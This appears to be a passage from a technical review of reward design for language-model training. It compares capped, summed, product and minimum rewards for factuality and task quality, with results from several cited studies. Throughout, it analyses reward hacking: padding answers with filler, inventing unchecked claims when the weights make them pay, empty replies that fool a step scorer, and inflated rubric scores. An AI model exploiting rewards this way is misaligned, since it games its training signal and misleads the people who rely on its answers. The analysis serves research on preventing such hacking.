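Work on models that should be both helpful and harmless uses methods closely related to the second use of the minimum. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) sets a reference level for each quality, estimates the probability that an answer beats it, and adds the logarithms of these probabilities. If the judgements are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference level for every quality.

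Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, and another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Summing the original rewards gives a tie. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced answer wins. Taking the minimum would give 0.90 and 0.45. The method behaves like a logical "and", but it uses a product rather than a minimum.

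The experiment's baseline was a weighted sum with the best of nine weights. An answer counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed rewards won more often in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. They were already ahead when the trained model was still close to the starting model and had little opportunity for reward hacking, so requiring both qualities seems to help apart from any effect on reward hacking. This is fairly good evidence that adjusting the weights of a sum isn't enough. However, the model that judged the wins was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

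*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) borrows from economics the idea that each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Its best version leaves the helpfulness reward alone and changes only the harmlessness reward, h, which is doubled below a threshold of zero and replaced above it by log(1 + h), which rises more and more slowly.

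An answer with helpfulness 2 and h = −1 has the same plain sum, 1, as an answer with 0.5 on both, but after the transformation the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.91. Excluding ties, a judge preferred the new model's answers on harmlessness in 75% of comparisons and on helpfulness in 52%.

This resembles the cap in treating the two scores differently and rewarding high values of one of them less. But its threshold is the same for every answer, while the cap uses each answer's own T. The comparison also somewhat favours the transformation, because Maura-Rivero and colleagues tuned its settings but used an equally weighted sum as the baseline. Giving harmlessness more weight in the sum might have narrowed the difference.

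### Evidence from molecule design

The clearest comparison between an average and something like a minimum comes from chemistry. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to modify drug molecules. The model must improve some properties of a molecule, such as its predicted toxicity, without worsening the others. A modification succeeds only if it meets all of these requirements. Similarity measures how much of the original structure remains.

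| Training | Success rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, ordinary average | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean and common scale | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| Separate normalization, ordinary average | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| Separate normalization, smooth minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| Separate normalization, smooth minimum and common scale | 47.0% | 0.59 |

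Training on an ordinary average left the model worse than before, apparently because the easy properties improved while the others got worse. Replacing the average with a geometric mean or a smooth minimum reversed the damage. The smooth minimum is nearly the formula of Hahami and colleagues with β = 1, here applied to different qualities.

Differences in scale could partly explain why the average failed in the GRPO runs, since some properties have much wider ranges than others. This is less likely in the runs with separate normalization, which first standardize each property within its group. Putting the properties on a common scale added another nine or ten points, which supports the view that a minimum works better when its scores are comparable.

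These results favour the cap's general approach, but the experiments differ from a capped bonus in two ways. Their rewards treat all properties symmetrically, which makes them closer to min(T, F) alone. And a chemistry program computes the properties, so there is no equivalent of fooling a judge by adding true but useless sentences.

### The lowest-scoring step

Other researchers take the minimum over the steps of a solution, because one wrong step can ruin the whole. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) trained a small model on mathematics using a reward model that scored each step. The reward for a solution was the average, product, maximum or minimum of its step scores. The minimum and the average lowered accuracy, while the maximum gave the best result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The trained model had only 1.3 billion parameters and the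 reward model 300 million, so a single misjudged step may often have decided the reward.

Taking the minimum had a better result in a larger experiment. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two methods of assigning credit to each step of a solution. One was the usual method, which sums the rewards for that step and all later ones. The other took the minimum of those rewards. Training with the sum collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average test score had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, and the best saved model scored 49.3%.

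The sum failed because the step scorer rated introductory thinking highly, so the model learned to write more of it and stopped solving the problems. Padding an answer with easy claims earns credit in a similar way. However, the sum of step scores grows with every additional step, while wF can never exceed w, so training on the plain sum of T and F would probably not collapse as quickly.

Taking the minimum didn't stop reward hacking permanently. At training step 270, the model began to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or empty ones, and the step scorer gave these high scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues then added a reward for correct final answers on about a tenth of the problems. Training remained stable and the average score rose to 53.3%. The capped reward includes a similar check from the start, because an answer with T = 0 earns nothing.

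### A minimum of logic and factuality

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, August 2026) tested a reward that uses the minimum of a factuality score and a logic score, and found no benefit. Each reasoning step gets seven scores, including these two. If the lower of the two is at least 0.5, the step earns a weighted average of all seven. Otherwise, it earns the lower score. The full reward is the average step reward, which is at most 1, plus 3 for a correct final answer and up to 0.5 for format.

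The model trained this way did about as well as one trained with plain GRPO, answering 19% of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly compared with 18%. Removing any one of the seven scores left the result between 18% and 20%.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad explain that the gate still turns everything into a single number before training uses it, which again loses the distinction between logic and factuality. They had more success with a rule for choosing among finished answers. A judge can overrule the majority answer only if the judge's choice appears word for word in the evidence and the majority's doesn't. If only a repaired answer appears there, it can replace both. On 300 HotpotQA questions, this rule was right 17.3% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the judge alone and 15.3% for the majority.

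Their explanation can't be the whole story, because the molecule experiment also combined several scores into one number and the choice of formula made a large difference. The set-up offers other explanations:

- In the main training runs, the model wrote only two answers per question. GRPO then gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart they are, so a formula matters only if it changes which answer is ahead.
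- A correct answer earns at least 3 and a wrong one at most 1.5. The gate can therefore change the order only when both answers are right or both are wrong.
- Training used one random seed and 500 questions per dataset, and the HotpotQA test of the separate scores ran for only 30 steps.

The study also had no run that used the same seven scores without a gate, so it compares a gated reward with one that lacks the step scores. A null result from this design is very weak evidence about whether a minimum is better than a sum.

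### Worst-case constraints

Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (*The Weakest Link*, October 2026) train a small student model to solve problems while staying close to a larger teacher's reasoning. The usual method subtracts a penalty that is larger when the student's text is less likely under the teacher. Because the penalty is added up over the whole text, many predictable words can offset one terrible step.

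Their method instead requires the average unlikelihood so far to stay below a bound at every point in the solution, and gives a large negative reward to any solution that crosses it. Later words can't repair a violation, but predictable words early on still leave room for a more unlikely word later. With a bound d, the tenth word can have an unlikelihood of up to 10d, and the hundredth up to 100d, if everything before it was perfectly predictable.

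The table gives the percentage of problems for which a judge accepted the reasoning as valid. The first two columns cover a set of competition mathematics problems, and the last covers a variant of GSM8K.

| Training | Qwen, competition problems | Llama, competition problems | Qwen, school problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 27.5 | 12.9 | 64.4 |
| Best of five penalty strengths | 29.5 | 12.5 | 64.0 |
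| Constraint, moderate bound | 30.0 | 14.1 | 65.8 |
| Constraint, strict bound | 26.4 | 13.9 | 59.0 |

The moderate constraint scored highest in all three settings, but it beat the next-best result by less than two points each time. Its main advantage was that it worked consistently. In pairwise comparisons, where a judge looked for gaps in the logic, its average win rates were 56.2%, 63.5% and 60.6%. One version of the penalty won 67.7% of comparisons in the first setting but only 40.5% in the second.

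Under both the constraint and the cap, success on one measure can't make up for failure on another. But the constraint imposes a severe penalty, while the cap withholds at most a share w of the task score. The results for the strict bound suggest that a severe rule can reduce accuracy. On the competition problems, the bound lowered Qwen's share of correct final answers from 34.9% to 28.8%, probably because the student couldn't imitate the teacher as closely as the bound required. A developer who set a high minimum for F might see the same effect on hard prompts.

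### An experiment that would test the cap

A useful test of the cap would keep the starting model, prompts, sources and judges the same and change only the reward formula. It would compare the plain sum, the capped reward, the multiplied bonus and the threshold gate, each at w = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The pure product and T alone have no weight to vary, so they add one version each. With three random seeds per version, the test would take 42 training runs.

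A fair comparison of the two formulas uses the best results each achieves over all its weights. At equal w, the cap puts less pressure on factuality than the plain sum does, so if the capped model wrote less filler, a lower w in the plain sum might have done just as well. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues similarly tried nine weights for their baseline.

If F is below T for nearly every answer, the cap will rarely change the reward, and the experiment can't show how it differs from the plain sum. The experimenters should therefore score a sample of answers before training and include enough prompts on which F is usually higher than T. Requests about obscure people would probably qualify. Requests for long answers about well-documented subjects would show what happens when F is below the cap.

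The way GRPO turns rewards into advantages also has to stay the same across runs. *GDPO* (2026) points out that when rewards are summed, a group with totals of 0 and 1 produces the same advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 2, even though the 2 means that an answer met two goals instead of one. It normalizes each reward separately to fix this. If only some of the runs did the same, it would be unclear whether the formula or the normalization had caused a difference. Groups of at least eight answers would let the size of the rewards matter more than it did in the August study. Repeating a few runs without dividing by the standard deviation would show how much the results depend on that step.

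The final scoring should be independent of the judges used in training, because a model may have learned to exploit them. Human raters who don't know which formula produced which answer could choose the more useful of two answers, mark sentences that don't help answer the question, and check a sample of claims against the sources. They would need to compare about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% over 50% at the 5% significance level. With 200 pairs, they could reliably detect only a preference of about 60% or more.

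Compared with the plain sum, the cap should reduce filler much more on prompts where F started above T than on prompts where it started below. If filler fell equally on both, the more likely cause would be that the factuality reward was weaker overall. If the plain sum with a lower factuality weight gave answers that were just as useful and well supported, developers would have little reason to use the cap.

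## What a small weight on the capped term leaves unsolved

Lowering w protects against citation padding even without a cap, because it shrinks the bonus an answer can get from filler. The table gives the rewards of the four worked answers at several weights. Only the padded answer has two columns, one with the cap and one without, because the cap doesn't affect the others.

| w | Padded and poor, plain sum | Padded and poor, capped | Middling and thinly sourced | Sound and supported | Impressive and unsupported |
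|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

At w = 0.1, the plain sum already puts the padded answer well below the middling one. Capping F lowers the padded answer's reward from 0.28 to 0.20 but doesn't change the ranking. When F is above T, the cap lowers the reward by w(F − T), which is at most w. Under the plain sum, the padded answer overtakes the middling one in this group only when w is above 0.25.

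The last column shows a problem that the cap doesn't fix. At w = 0.1, an impressive answer with no support scores 0.81, while the sound one scores only 0.80 even with its factuality bonus at the cap. In general, an answer with F = 0 outranks a supported one (with F at least as high as T) whenever (1 − w) times the unsupported answer's T exceeds the supported answer's T.

A low weight therefore makes the cap nearly redundant against padding and reduces the reward for fabrication only slightly. The cap does more at higher weights. At w = 0.5, the unsupported answer drops to 0.45, and the cap keeps the padded answer in last place, whereas the plain sum would rank it second. The padded answer stays last in this group up to w = 0.75.

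### The price of an invented claim

Few answers are entirely unsupported. More often, a model adds an invented claim or two to an otherwise well-sourced answer, and the reward it loses for each one depends on the answer's length.

Suppose an answer has T = 0.8, and its sources support eight of its ten claims, so F is also 0.8. The model then adds an invented claim that satisfies one more criterion in a rubric of 20 equally weighted criteria. T rises by 0.05 and F falls to 8/11, or 0.73. The reward rises from 0.80 to 0.84 at w = 0.1, but falls to 0.79 at w = 0.5. It stays at 0.80 when w is about 0.41.

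Longer answers make the invention cheaper, because one more claim barely changes the supported share:

| Claims in the answer (80% supported) | Fall in F from one invented claim | Inventing it pays if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.020 | 0.72 |

While F stays above T, the reward deducts nothing for invented claims, whatever the weight. If T = 0.5 and nine of ten claims have support, the model can add eight invented claims before F falls to 0.5 and the deduction begins.

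These calculations assume that the judge credits an invented claim as readily as a true one. A rubric that states the correct facts makes this less likely. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, 58% of the criteria check specific facts against documents collected beforehand. The paper tested these criteria on 750 reports by replacing three to five facts in each, such as names, dates and years, with plausible errors. The original scored higher than the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% when the rubrics were written from the question and a web search.

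A factual rubric of this kind checks some of what F checks, so a small w is less dangerous with one than without. But even the better rubrics, which have about seven criteria each, missed 46 of the 750 corrupted reports. A long report contains many claims that no criterion mentions, and only the factuality term checks those.

### When a small weight has a large effect

In GRPO, a term's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies within the group. When answers tie on T and their F values are below the cap, w cancels out, as in the earlier examples, and only factuality determines the advantages.

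Most groups fall somewhere between a tie and a wide spread. A rough measure of the capped term's influence is its weighted standard deviation as a share of the two weighted standard deviations added together. With w = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the capped term:

| Standard deviation of T in the group | Approximate influence of the capped term |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 31% |
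| 0.02 | 53% |
| 0 | 100% |

*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning written music into computer programs, also warns that when rewards are summed, a component with high variance can dominate the advantage even when other components have substantial weights.

This boost from GRPO partly makes up for a small w. When several answers do the task equally well, training favours the best supported one at full strength, which is what most developers would want. Such ties are probably common, because a judge that grades in whole points, or a rubric with few criteria, can produce only a limited number of scores. But GRPO gives the same boost to filler that has raised F toward the cap. It also doesn't help with the impressive unsupported answer in a group where T varies widely, because the factuality term has only about a tenth of the influence there.

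### Normalizing each score separately

*GDPO* changes the order of the steps. GRPO adds the weighted scores and then normalizes the total. GDPO does the following:

1. For each score, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
3. Normalize these sums again over the whole batch, which contains many prompts.

The third step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more scores. Leaving it out occasionally made training fail. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) already uses the method to train a search agent, whose task is close to sourced writing.

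To apply GDPO to the capped reward, a developer would normalize T and min(T, F) separately. Suppose four answers all have T = 1 and F values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The T term is then zero and the capped term has a weight of 0.1, so the advantages before the batch step are −0.13, −0.04, +0.04 and +0.13, a tenth of their size under GRPO. The batch step scales all groups by the same factor, so the tied group has little influence as long as T varies in the others. If T is tied in every group, as may happen late in training, the batch step scales the advantages back up to full size.

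Within a single group, GDPO gives the same ranking as a capped reward with a different weight, w′:

w′ / (1 − w′) = w / (1 − w) × (standard deviation of T) / (standard deviation of the capped term)

One of the cap's guarantees therefore still holds: no worse answer can outrank an answer whose F is at least as high as its T. But the penalty for fabrication now varies between groups. For the four worked answers, the two standard deviations are similar, so w = 0.1 becomes 0.09, and the unsupported answer still ranks first. If the answers are close on T and far apart on F, w′ is much smaller. The next table shows a group in which the better answers have less support, again with w = 0.1. The GDPO column omits the batch step.

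| T | F | Capped reward | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 | +1.3 | −1.1 |
| 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.798 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.796 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.794 | −1.3 | +1.1 |

The two methods push the model in opposite directions on the same scores. GRPO favours the fully capped answer because, even at w = 0.1, a gap of 0.6 in F adds more to the reward than a gap of 0.06 in T. GDPO first scales both gaps to the same size, so T then outweighs F by nine to one. A difference of 0.02 in T may be just noise in the judge's grading, so a developer who switches to GDPO with a small w could train on that noise and neglect large differences in support. A higher w would be the obvious correction.

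Some versions of GRPO skip the division, which keeps a small weight small but may leave it too small. *GDPO* tested this on tool calling, where a model has to choose the right program and fill in its inputs. The correctness score ranged from −3 to 3, and the format score was 0 or 1. The figures are averages over five training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
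|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. The paper attributes this to unstable training. Another possible cause is that the correctness score could vary six times as much as the format score. A factuality term with w = 0.1 would be at a similar disadvantage.

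### A capped bonus for short answers

*GDPO* also includes what amounts to a test of the cap, with length in place of factuality. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, learned to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). T was 1 for a correct answer, and the length score was 1 for staying within the limit. In some runs every short answer earned the length bonus, as in the plain sum, while in others only correct short answers did. Because both scores are either 0 or 1, the second rule is the same as capping the length score at T.

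Both scores had equal weight, so w was 0.5. The table averages the published results over five sets of problems.

| Reward | Accuracy, GRPO | Over the limit, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over the limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.0% | 54.2% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| Plain sum | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| Capped | 68.3% | 10.7% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

The cap weakened the pressure to be brief under both methods, as expected when wrong answers can't earn the bonus. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points under GDPO but did not improve on average under GRPO, although GRPO's accuracy on AIME, the hardest set, rose from 50.2% to 53.3%.

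The experiment also varied w. Under the plain sum, lowering w from 0.5 to 0.43 or 0.33 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.2. The paper's explanation is that the model maximizes an easy score first, almost regardless of its weight. Under the plain sum, the length score was nearly perfect within about 100 steps, while accuracy dropped. With the cap, which ties the easy score to the hard one, the share rose steadily as w fell, so the weight worked as a control again.

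Factuality is harder to improve than brevity, so the weight may matter more from the start. But where filler makes F easy to raise, the weight may matter less, and a developer who lowers w from 0.5 to 0.33 to reduce padding might see little change.

### Citation weights in research agents

Developers of research agents tend to give citations a small weight. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 for citations, 0.2 for format and 0.1 for searching. Format and searching scores soon stop varying between answers, and constants have no effect in GRPO, so only the rubric and citation weights matter. The citation share of those two weights is w = 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. In *Dr.Credit*, the weights are 0.70 for the rubric and 0.15 for citations, so w = 0.18.

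Support for the claims carries even less weight than this, because 40% of each citation reward is for links that point to a document the agent retrieved. A report whose links all meet that test but support none of its claims still earns that 40%, so it loses only 0.09 of the total reward in *Dr.Credit* and 0.12 in *DEEPRUBRIC*. An unsupported report with a rubric score of 0.80 would outrank a perfectly cited one with a rubric score below 0.67 in *Dr.Credit*, or below 0.56 in *DEEPRUBRIC*. A cap wouldn't change this, because the unsupported report's citation score is already below its rubric score.

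Neither paper compares different citation weights. *Dr.Credit* tests 53 settings, but they concern the credit for individual searches and page visits. *DEEPRUBRIC* varies how the rubrics are made.

Shao and colleagues came closest to testing the weight when they trained DR Tulu. They turned the citation reward off after step 650 because it had stopped improving and checking every claim slowed training dramatically. They turned it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because citation quality had dropped. The citation reward therefore had a weight of zero for about two-thirds of the run.

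In a short comparison, removing the citation reward did not lower scores. Shao and colleagues trained two copies of the step-650 checkpoint up to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without it. The copy without the reward averaged 61.2 on four benchmarks, and the copy with it averaged 60.6. On ScholarQA-CS2, a set of scientific questions whose score includes citation quality, they scored 86.7 and 86.4, respectively.

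The numbers drift over the longer run. The table shows results on ScholarQA-CS2. The first and last rows come from Shao and colleagues, and the middle two come from *DEEPRUBRIC*, which used DR Tulu as its main comparison.

| DR Tulu checkpoint | Rubric score | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.4 | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| Step 1,000 | 84.8 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
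| Step 1,900 | 89.6 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Step 4,000 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 71.6 |

Citation quality improved greatly in the first 1,000 steps. After that, the rubric score kept rising while citation recall fell by 4.5 points, even though the reward was turned back on for the last 650 steps. This is one run, and small differences between the two papers' evaluations could account for part of the decline. Still, it suggests that a model continues to cite well for a while without being rewarded for it, then slowly gets worse.

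### Training on support, coverage or both

Wang and colleagues compared w = 0, w = 0.5 and w = 1, using rubric coverage as T and their pass-or-fail F. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 4,000 prompts. Half the prompts came with documents to answer from, and the rest were ordinary questions people asked a chatbot.

Two strong models wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a third merged the results into a list of at most 25 points. Required points make up 0.8 of the coverage score and optional points 0.2, but optional points count only once the answer covers every required point.

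Five rewards went into the comparison:

- Support only (w = 1).
- Coverage only (w = 0).
- Support and coverage, half each (w = 0.5).
- Support, coverage and relevance, with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The relevance term is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.
- Support with small bonuses for detail and relevance, adapted from the earlier reward by Chen and colleagues. It has no rubric.

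The first three columns of results are averages over four factuality benchmarks. The last two cover tasks unlike those in training. One is CL-bench, which scores answers against checklists, and the other is creative writing, scored by the share of comparisons won against a fixed model. Each cell gives the result for Qwen first and DeepSeek second.

| Reward | Answers with full support | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
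|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.214 / 0.206 | 0.459 / 0.364 | 16.0 / 19.4 | 0.126 / 0.064 | 0.208 / 0.046 |
| Support only | 0.412 / 0.512 | 0.334 / 0.163 | 11.7 / 8.6 | 0.090 / 0.017 | 0.108 / 0.016 |
| Support, detail, relevance | 0.308 / 0.496 | 0.418 / 0.223 | 19.9 / 8.9 | 0.131 / 0.025 | 0.206 / 0.024 |
| Support and coverage | 0.258 / 0.499 | 0.480 / 0.457 | 23.0 / 17.3 | 0.135 / 0.075 | 0.180 / 0.028 |
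| Support, coverage, relevance | 0.273 / 0.382 | 0.499 / 0.461 | 24.9 / 17.8 | 0.136 / 0.095 | 0.292 / 0.058 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 / 0.149 | 0.546 / 0.528 | 36.0 / 34.5 | 0.159 / 0.092 | 0.376 / 0.056 |

Training on coverage alone reduced full support with DeepSeek, as it did with Qwen. A small w therefore has to offset this decline before it can produce a net improvement. None of the runs used a weight near 0.1, so they don't show whether that would be enough.

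The two models responded differently to a higher weight. Raising w from 0.5 to 1 increased DeepSeek's full support by only 1.3 points and reduced its coverage by 29 points, so the support term had already achieved almost all it could at 0.5. Qwen's support kept rising up to w = 1, and its coverage fell more gradually.

Training on support alone also hurt performance on the unfamiliar tasks, cutting DeepSeek's score on CL-bench by nearly three quarters. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained this way become cautious on all tasks, including those that don't call for sources. They added a fixed penalty for very short answers because answers in early DeepSeek runs shrank within a few training steps.

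The mixture with relevance was the only reward that beat the untrained model on full support, CL-bench and creative writing for both models. Some of the margins are tiny (0.136 against 0.126 on CL-bench for Qwen), and repeated runs might well change this result.

The relevance term also shows that a weight of 0.1 can have a large effect. When a tenth of the reward moved from coverage to relevance, Qwen's creative writing score rose from 0.180 to 0.292 and DeepSeek's full support score fell from 0.499 to 0.382. Relevance may often have had more influence than coverage, despite its smaller weight. If half the answers in a group pass a pass-or-fail test, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, which contributes 0.05 at a weight of 0.1. Coverage with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.04.

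The averages hide a large difference between kinds of question. On the benchmark that supplies documents, the equal mixture raised DeepSeek's rate of full support from 0.37 to 0.78, slightly above the 0.76 from training on support alone. It also raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.73, so this model didn't have to give up coverage for support when it had the documents. On LongFact, which asks for long factual answers without supplying documents, the same mixture raised Qwen's rate of full support by less than two points.

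In the equal mixture without a cap, a nearly empty answer with T = 0.1 and no unsupported sentence gets 0.55, while a thorough one with T = 0.8 and a single unsupported sentence gets 0.40. A cap would have lowered the first score to 0.10 and left the second at 0.40, removing most of the reason to write less. With a pass-or-fail F, however, unsupported sentences after the first carry no further penalty, and a cap wouldn't fix that.

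### Making unsupported claims cost more

The simplest remedy is to raise w. The cap makes this safer because padding a poor answer adds no reward at any weight once F exceeds T. The impressive answer with T = 0.9 and no support loses to a supported one with T = 0.8 only if w exceeds 0.11, and to a supported one with T = 0.6 only if w exceeds 0.33.

However, a higher weight increases the reward for filler below the cap. If T = 0.8 and F = 0.6, using filler to raise F to 0.8 adds 0.02 to the reward at w = 0.1 and 0.10 at w = 0.5. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that very high weights make models say less and do worse on other tasks. In the customer-support study, stronger pressure for factuality likewise left more customers' needs unaddressed.

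Another remedy is to set a floor for F and cut the whole reward when F falls below it. For instance, a developer could multiply the capped reward by F/0.5 whenever F is below 0.5. The impressive unsupported answer would then get 0 at any w, and the sound one would still get 0.80. But at w = 0.1, the middling answer, with F = 0.1, would drop from 0.46 to 0.09 and rank below the padded one at 0.20, which is the ranking the cap was meant to prevent.

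Filler can also lift an answer over the floor. An answer with two supported claims out of ten needs only six filler claims to reach F = 0.5. A stricter rule that gives no reward below the floor has the same drawback on hard prompts as a pass-or-fail reward, because every answer in a group may fail.

The third remedy is a separate penalty for claims that the evidence contradicts:

reward = capped reward − c × (share of claims contradicted)

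With c = 1 and w = 0.1, a contradicted claim in a ten-claim answer lowers the reward by 0.10, ten times the most that an ordinary unsupported claim can lower it. The penalty also applies when F is above T, where the capped reward does not penalize false claims. It does not apply to claims that are merely hard to check, so the model has less incentive to avoid making claims.

A penalty on contradicted claims reaches very few claims because, as Song and colleagues found, evidence seldom contradicts a claim outright. Sources will rarely be able to contradict an invented quotation or private meeting, so the penalty would push a model toward inventions that nobody can check.

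Filler also dilutes a penalty based on the share of claims that are false. Adding ten supported filler claims to a ten-claim answer with one false claim would halve its penalty. Subtracting a fixed 0.05 for each contradicted claim prevents this, but then a report with 100 claims and three errors loses 0.15, while a ten-claim answer with one error loses 0.05, even though its error rate is more than three times as high.

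## What happens when the task score or the factuality score is wrong

At any weight, the capped reward is reliable only if both scores are accurate. Errors in T do the most damage because the reward can't exceed T. Suppose the judge is swayed by citations and gives a poor answer T = 0.4 instead of the 0.2 it deserves, while F is 1. The error raises the capped reward by 0.20, from 0.20 to 0.40, but it raises the plain sum at w = 0.3 by only 0.14, from 0.44 to 0.58.

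The capped reward is still the lower of the two, but it has lost most of its protective effect. The middling answer of the four worked ones gets 0.38 at w = 0.3. The padded answer scores higher than that if the judge overrates the padded answer's T by more than 0.18.

A judge that counts sources without checking them would make this kind of mistake. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) trained a simple preference model on four surface features of citations, such as their number, without telling it whether the cited works existed. In 86% of 3,600 pairs, it preferred a fully trained model's answer to that of its base model, the version before any training on instructions. This was mostly because the trained model averaged 1.31 citations per answer and the base model 0.09. The result doesn't show that the language models that grade rubrics judge citations this superficially.

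### Rubric scores that rise while answers get worse

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives more direct evidence that training inflates rubric scores. It separates two causes. The judge can credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric can omit something that matters. The paper trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and used three frontier models to check each judge's verdicts.

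The paper measured the judge's errors on criteria that the judge had started to credit since the last saved version of the model. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges mistakenly credited answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied the required point, or covered the right topic without making the specific claim.

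A better judge doesn't help with omissions from the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on correctness or on leaving something out, so adding material was the surest way to gain points. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the paper reports no retraining with a different balance of criteria.

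*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a larger reversal. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested the answers against separate criteria written by physicians. Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case. One of them required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

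Cutting the answers by 42% left the physicians' score roughly unchanged, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The paper attributes it to the compensation between easy and critical criteria mentioned earlier. The cap stops F from compensating for a low T, but it doesn't prevent compensation between criteria within T.

### Criteria for what an answer should leave out

An obvious remedy is to add absence-based criteria, which penalise errors and unnecessary material. Ryu and colleagues tried several ways of adding them on medical questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge without the rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

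| Reward | Rubric coverage | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 3.1% |
| General criteria for necessity and correctness added | 37.6% | 4.3% |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% |
| New criteria added during training | 38.7% | 10.6% |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% |

The untrained model covered 22.6%. Adding or reweighting criteria barely helped, but the precision score, which counts only sentences that are both necessary and correct, greatly changed the outcome. After training with general criteria added, the model met 34.0% of the absence-based criteria, down from 40.4% before training.

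Compensation probably explains this too, since extra material that fails one criterion can meet several others. Precision is harder to exploit this way, because every useless sentence lowers it.

How precision and coverage were combined also affected the results. With a plain average, the model reached only 26.2% coverage, because higher precision made up for the missing content. With the harmonic mean, it reached 32.5% coverage at nearly the same precision.

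*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes absence-based criteria more powerful by letting them cancel other credit. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns points only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. The paper edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100:

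| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups with failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase changed either reward by about one point, so the last two edits had almost no effect under the weighted sum. Training with the groups raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, but the physicians' score is still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

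For the capped reward, the precision-based score looks like the better choice for T. It would lower the cap for a wordy or inaccurate answer, and F could then mainly measure whether the sources support the claims.

### Answers that only claim to meet the rubric

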